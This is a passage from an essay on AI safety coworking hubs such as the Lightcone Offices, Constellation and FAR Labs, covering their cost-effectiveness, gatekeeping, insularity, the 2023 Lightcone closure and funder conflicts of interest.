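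The critic used the mistaken budget of $185,000 a month. The correct figure is about $116,000, which would support 31 people at the critic's rate of $3,700 per person. That is still three times the hub's benefit. But if the hub had 100 full-time users instead of 30, the same assumption of a one-third loss would give it a benefit of 33 researchers, and the two plans would be about even.

But a third is a very generous allowance. It is more than 13 hours of a 40-hour week, far more than meals and office help could plausibly save, so most of it would have to come from working near other researchers. If a hub saves each of 100 members three hours a week, it adds the equivalent of only seven or eight full-time researchers. On time saved alone, the critic's plan would be much better, provided the new people were about as good as the existing ones.

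A member of Lightcone's team disputed that, arguing that giving people money usually produces nothing, noise, or work shaped by existing incentives. They said it is easy to find 50 people who will take a salary but much harder to get them to do specific, difficult things. They gave the example of MATS participants, many of whom had tried to write useful posts for LessWrong, though only a few had produced great ones. At $3,700 a month for salary, lodging and a desk, the European plan would also have struggled to attract anyone with a good alternative. The critic acknowledged that the new people would take longer to become productive.

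The reply is a good argument against funding 50 strangers, but a much weaker one against giving the money to the hub's existing members, whom the hub has already selected and who already have funding for their work. Each of the 100 could have received $13,950 a year. At LISA's list prices, that would pay for a dedicated desk and weekday meals for about eleven months, and anyone who preferred to work at home could have spent it on a part-time assistant. Members would have had to arrange this themselves, but only once or twice a year. Cash would not have put them in the same office, so a hub that costs no less than the alternatives has to justify its cost by the company it provides or the errands its staff take on.

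The respondent's reply is also an argument against free offices, since people may come for a free desk just as they may apply for free money. The respondent partly accepted this and wrote that free offices are worthwhile only where good teams are already working.

The two sides also disagreed about whether money was scarce. The critic thought that useful projects were going unfunded. The respondent had become used to two multi-billion-dollar funders who couldn't find enough to spend their money on, and so didn't believe that the offices were taking grants from anybody else. One of those funders, FTX, had already collapsed by the time of the exchange. Funders with more money than good projects should be willing to pay a lot for an extra hour from a researcher they trust, perhaps more than $200. Funders who are turning good applicants away can buy research hours at the cost of a stipend, so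 a hub has to meet the much harder test in the $50 column.

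## Gatekeeping, insularity and the closing of the Lightcone Offices

Members of the Lightcone Offices got a free desk, two free meals a day and the company of well-known researchers. Such an offer attracts more people than there are desks. In the EA Forum discussion *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a Lightcone team member guessed that it had bought about 40 standing desks. About 140 people had access in the summer of 2022.

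Commercial offices mostly use price to limit who gets in, but the staff of a free office have to act as gatekeepers and judge applicants. If they admit people whose work they respect, a keycard becomes evidence of that respect. More people then apply, because anyone who wants a job, a grant or an introduction has a reason to want the keycard, even if they would work perfectly well at home.

A researcher who had used the offices almost since they opened gave much the same account after the closure. The researcher wrote that Lightcone had to turn many people away because its desks were free, and that the resulting contest for status burned out its staff.

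### Why Lightcone closed the offices

In January 2023, Lightcone announced the closure to members on its internal message board, and it published the messages that March. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace wrote them for people who worked in the building, so they are unusually frank. But they are two people's impressions, and Pace wrote his quickly.

Habryka had built the offices to help three overlapping communities grow: effective altruism, AI alignment research and the rationality community, which formed around LessWrong and tries to reason more accurately. He had assumed these communities were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping them grow was the best thing to do. By January 2023 he no longer believed they were on track, and thought there was a fair chance that helping them grow did harm.

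The collapse of FTX, a major funder of EA, had a lot to do with this. Habryka saw the fraud as an extreme case of a loose attitude to honesty he found throughout the community. But his doubts began earlier, since one of the messages dates from October 2022, the month before the collapse.

In that earlier message, Habryka complained of a worsening inner circle. Lightcone and Constellation had brought more money and status to the Bay Area, and he worried about being left out of something important, although he ran one of the two offices. He had also given in to strong social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward, which he came to think was "probably a terrible mistake". He also gave a reason to discount these complaints. His surroundings were becoming more professional, which he disliked, and people in that position often invent clever arguments for the way things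 used to be.

Pace said Lightcone invited people whose work on existential risk the team respected, and people in good standing in the EA community, for instance because a major foundation funded them or many people read their research. It excluded anyone who had broken important norms, by lying or committing sexual assault, and anyone whom many others would find repellent or frightening to work beside. Any shared office has to exclude people who assault others, but excluding people for poor social skills is harder to defend, and seems to be how the awkward people Habryka mentioned lost their places.

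Over the last year, Pace had come to base his decisions mostly on people's good standing, which he no longer trusted. Many newcomers seemed to him to want a well-paid job among pleasant people. One had come to look for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two of the best-known alignment researchers, but admitted that they knew little about Yudkowsky and were repeating what a colleague often said.

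One reader didn't see the problem, since Lightcone could admit whomever it liked. A Lightcone team member replied that the offices existed to support the EA community, and Lightcone could not decide alone who belonged to it. The same person had made a point of welcoming people from countries and organisations with few connections, even without being excited about their work. The rule let in some outsiders, but it also meant that Lightcone tended to admit people backed by a large funder, whatever its own staff thought of their work.

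Pace was also disappointed in what happened inside the offices. He saw few new projects except among people who already had a long history together, and he thought members did little to help each other improve. He named some exceptions, such as a series of mathematics talks. He also found an office hard to experiment with, because once you have promised people a desk, you mostly have to leave them alone. MATS participants came for two and a half months, but he would rather have met them at a four-day workshop and then invested in the best few.

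These complaints matter less if a hub's purpose is to save people time, since an office can do that and otherwise leave them alone. Pace wanted the Lightcone Offices to change how people thought, which is a much higher standard. He may have underrated what the offices did achieve, since he learned of several good effects only when he interviewed members about the closure.

### Saving time for work that does harm

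Saving researchers' time is useful only if their research is useful. A hub that makes everyone more productive also speeds up the people who are making mistakes, and the break-even calculation leaves this out because it gives every freed hour a positive value.

Suppose an hour of good work is worth $100 and an hour of harmful work does $100 of damage. If a quarter of the freed hours go to harmful work, the average freed hour is worth only $50. Each of 100 members of the Lightcone Offices would then have had to gain 6.1 hours a week, instead of 3.0, to cover the cost. If half go to harmful work, the benefit and the damage cancel out, and the office can't cover its cost however many hours it frees.

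Habryka's main example of safety research doing damage was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop. The method trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers. He guessed that it removed an obstacle to selling language models, which led to heavy investment and perhaps an arms race between Microsoft and Google. He also believed that people from these communities had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he would have preferred a world without any of the three.

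Nobody knows what share of the work is harmful. Habryka thought that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field look respectable. A commenter put the share at 10 to 20 per cent, and Habryka wanted to add all of DeepMind's safety effort. A researcher there replied that the description fit much of his own work, which he defended as worthwhile, but that applying it to everyone was "pretty wild". None of these estimates can go into the formula, because making a field respectable may well be useful.

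In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a philosopher who had been at Oxford in the early days of EA argued that, by the founders' own reasoning, the rationality community they preferred deserves a large share of the blame if worrying about AI has mainly made AI arrive sooner. The philosopher added that the parts of EA they criticised had helped save many lives through donations to a malaria charity. The philosopher admitted to a tribal bias, but the point seems fair. Pace had named two rationalist organisations among the projects that shared his values, and Habryka's own account of the harm would count against them.

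The same objection applies to grants and salaries, so a funder who thinks the field does more harm than good should stop paying for all of it, not just the meals. The particular problem with a hub is that it helps many people at once. A grantmaker can reject a single proposal, whereas Habryka thought Lightcone had been growing everything around it "pretty indiscriminately". Pace wanted a much more discerning boundary, but it is hard to see how he could have drawn one around free desks without making membership even more coveted and the inner-circle problem worse.

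### A funder and its grantee in one building

In the spring of 2023 Omega, the anonymous account that had passed on the complaint about Constellation's servers, published a long critique of Redwood Research. Two technical AI safety researchers, who thought signing the critique would damage their careers, helped write it. Redwood still ran Constellation at the time. Open Philanthropy was Redwood's main funder, and one of its two chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Many Open Philanthropy staff worked at Constellation and paid Redwood for the space. Omega also reported personal relationships between people at Redwood and Open Philanthropy grantmakers.

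Omega feared that the foundation could not judge Redwood impartially. Researchers often publish partly to convince funders, but Omega thought Redwood had little need to, because its funder could learn about the work in person. As a result, other researchers had less to read and criticise.

A commenter replied that investors often take a board seat at a company they fund, and that people consider this responsible. Sharing a building can also teach a grantmaker things about a team that no written report would reveal, but only about the teams in the building. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, was disappointed that Open Philanthropy had not funded some academics he considered obvious choices. A grantmaker there answered that Steinhardt had sent a list of names in November and December, that requests from groups hurt by the FTX collapse had taken up the following weeks,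 and that some of the academics should have heard from the foundation sooner. Shared offices did not cause this delay, but it shows how scarce a grantmaker's attention can be, and people who eat lunch with a grantmaker get some of that attention without applying.

About ten people, half of them members of Constellation, told Omega that they felt pressure to conform or defer there, for instance in conversations at lunch. A reader objected that this was too vague, since every workplace expects some conformity. Omega explained that people felt they had to behave the way they imagined funders and senior leaders wanted. It thought the pressure was stronger at Constellation than at the Lightcone Offices or Open Philanthropy's offices. Between five and ten people, two or three of them members, also felt that others at Constellation and elsewhere saw them more as potential partners than as colleagues.

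One of the people running Constellation replied that the team cared a lot about making the place welcoming, and gave an email address for feedback. Constellation also had an anonymous feedback form, but only for use inside the hub. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, shared many of Omega's concerns and disagreed with other parts of the critique, but wrote mostly about the pace of research. A woman from ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that she felt very comfortable at Constellation and had never felt she needed to defer. She added that she was happy to hold her ground and sometimes didn't notice things that bothered others.

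All this is second-hand and concerns a few people in early 2023. Constellation has since separated from Redwood, so Redwood is no longer its own funder's landlord. But the foundation continued to fund the hub, and members who hope for a grant still have a reason to be agreeable when they eat lunch with a grantmaker.

### Insularity

Insularity is a common complaint about AI safety as a whole. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. Each was asked what mistakes the field had made, and eight called it too insular. Some thought it had dismissed researchers who study present harms such as racism and sexism in AI systems, some wanted more contact with universities or the social sciences, and others disliked the jargon. Holly Elmore suspected the insularity was deliberate, because people in the field wanted to work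 only with those who thought as they did. Four of the 17 also thought too many people in the field adopted the views of a few leaders.

The interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach, so eight out of 17 is not an estimate for the field. The question also didn't mention offices. The link to hubs comes from the interviewer, who started the project because many ideas in AI safety exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and coworking spaces. If that is right, the talk that members value so highly puts everybody who isn't there at a disadvantage, because a researcher in Nairobi, for example, can read a paper but can't overhear why the people in Berkeley stopped believing it.

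The hubs' shared location makes this worse. Austin (2025), in *Fundraising for Mox*, recalls that none of the hub leaders had a good answer when asked why all the hubs were in Berkeley. If the hubs simply followed one another there, they could easily follow one another in other things.

Outsiders have been much harsher. The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley* claims that Silicon Valley is inventing its own cult religions and describes Lighthaven, the former Rose Garden Inn, as a compound. The article quotes Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, who compares the rationalist and EA communities to religions that distract people from present problems with a fantastical future. His criticism concerns their beliefs and would apply equally if they all worked from home. "Compound" is also a poor description of a venue for hire. People inside these communities do worry about cults, however.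 The philosopher who criticised Lightcone's founders counted at least three occasions when rationalists had either formed a cult or been falsely accused of forming one.

### Charging members, and other remedies

The long-standing user of the Lightcone Offices recommended that the next hub charge for desks, even if grants covered most of the price. Members could bring guests if they paid for them, perhaps after a few free visits. Staff would then have to refuse far fewer people, and fewer people would leave feeling judged.

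In early 2025, a reader asked Habryka why he was running Lighthaven after deciding that a similar project might have been harmful. He answered that charging for most things makes social life at Lighthaven "a lot less weird and sycophantic", which he thought worth the loss of some useful arrangements. He also said Lighthaven was less insular because its large events bring in people from neighbouring communities. Only about 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own team, are based there permanently.

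This is the owner's view of his own venue, and it does not show that charging solved the problem. Habryka also called Lighthaven "a lot more curated" than the old offices, so Lightcone still chooses whom to support, but it now chooses far fewer people. The smaller numbers may explain most of the change.

Fees also favour researchers whom funders have already chosen. A few foundations supply much of the field's money, so their grantees are often the ones who can pay for a desk. Pace distrusted funding as a sign of merit, but charging a fee makes it a criterion again. A researcher with an unfashionable idea and no grant can afford neither the desk nor the guest fee. Subsidised places, which LISA has offered, would help, but somebody has to decide who deserves them.

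A hub can also admit people who do different kinds of work. LISA and Mox both have a mixed membership, so their members are at least unlikely to agree about everything. Mox also gives people from partner organisations, including Redwood, FAR.AI, GovAI and Lightcone Infrastructure, free access twice a month. This access helps people in Berkeley and San Francisco meet, but most of them are already insiders, so it does less to reduce insularity than the mixed membership.

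The office user who wanted fees also wanted a hub to select members for their outlook. In this user's view, at least 60 to 70 per cent of members should be curious about how agents (systems that pursue goals) work, and not merely anxious to prevent disaster. A similar majority should be working hard to improve themselves or others. Few should work mainly on strategy, forecasting or building up the field, because anyone can easily discuss these topics and they had taken over conversation at the Lightcone Offices. The user argued that any criteria must exclude some competent and prominent people, or the hub will end up selecting for prominence.

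One commenter strongly disagreed, saying it would be quite bad to tie a hub to one approach to AI safety. Another thought this was fine for a single, smaller office, but wanted 10 to 20 per cent of its members to work on strategy, so that somebody would notice if the technical work was useless. This second commenter also wanted there to be offices where most people worked on strategy.

The user's last point is a good one, because a rule that never turns away anybody important is probably selecting for importance. But selecting for outlook would make each hub more uniform, which is only safe if researchers with other views have somewhere else to go. They do in the Bay Area, but in London a narrow rule at LISA would leave many people without a place.

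### Depending on a hub

A hub that does its members' practical work also leaves them unprepared to do it themselves. Lightcone announced the closure of its offices on 26 January 2023 and closed them on 24 March, giving members just over eight weeks' notice. The offices closed because the founders had changed their minds about the community. Members had done nothing to cause the closure, and the meals and desks were as good as before.

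Lightcone tried to close the offices considerately. In the weeks before the announcement, Pace interviewed 13 members and the heads of the three organisations that had their main office there: FAR.AI, AI Impacts (which studies how AI is likely to develop) and Encultured (a small company). He judged that eight weeks would be enough for the MATS mentorships to finish and for the organisations to make new plans, and he offered to help anyone the closure left in difficulty.

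A commenter understood that the organisations had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same funders who paid for Lightcone's, and asked what the closure was meant to achieve if the organisations' work would continue. If Habryka was right that the office was speeding up harmful work, closing it did little to slow that work once other people had opened a replacement, though it did free his own team to do something else.

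According to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, FAR.AI spent the first six months of its new office, FAR Labs, setting up the space and arranging food and equipment. A hub is supposed to take these jobs off a research organisation, and FAR.AI was now doing them for other groups as well as itself.

Independent researchers, who had no employer to arrange a desk for them, had a harder time finding a place. After those six months FAR Labs was looking for one to three more organisations and "perhaps a handful" of independent members, and it wanted no more than 50 people overall. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) reports that it had about 40 by December. More than 100 people had held long-term access to the Lightcone Offices, so most of them must have gone elsewhere.

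Longer notice would have helped, but a hub can't easily promise more than its own lease allows.
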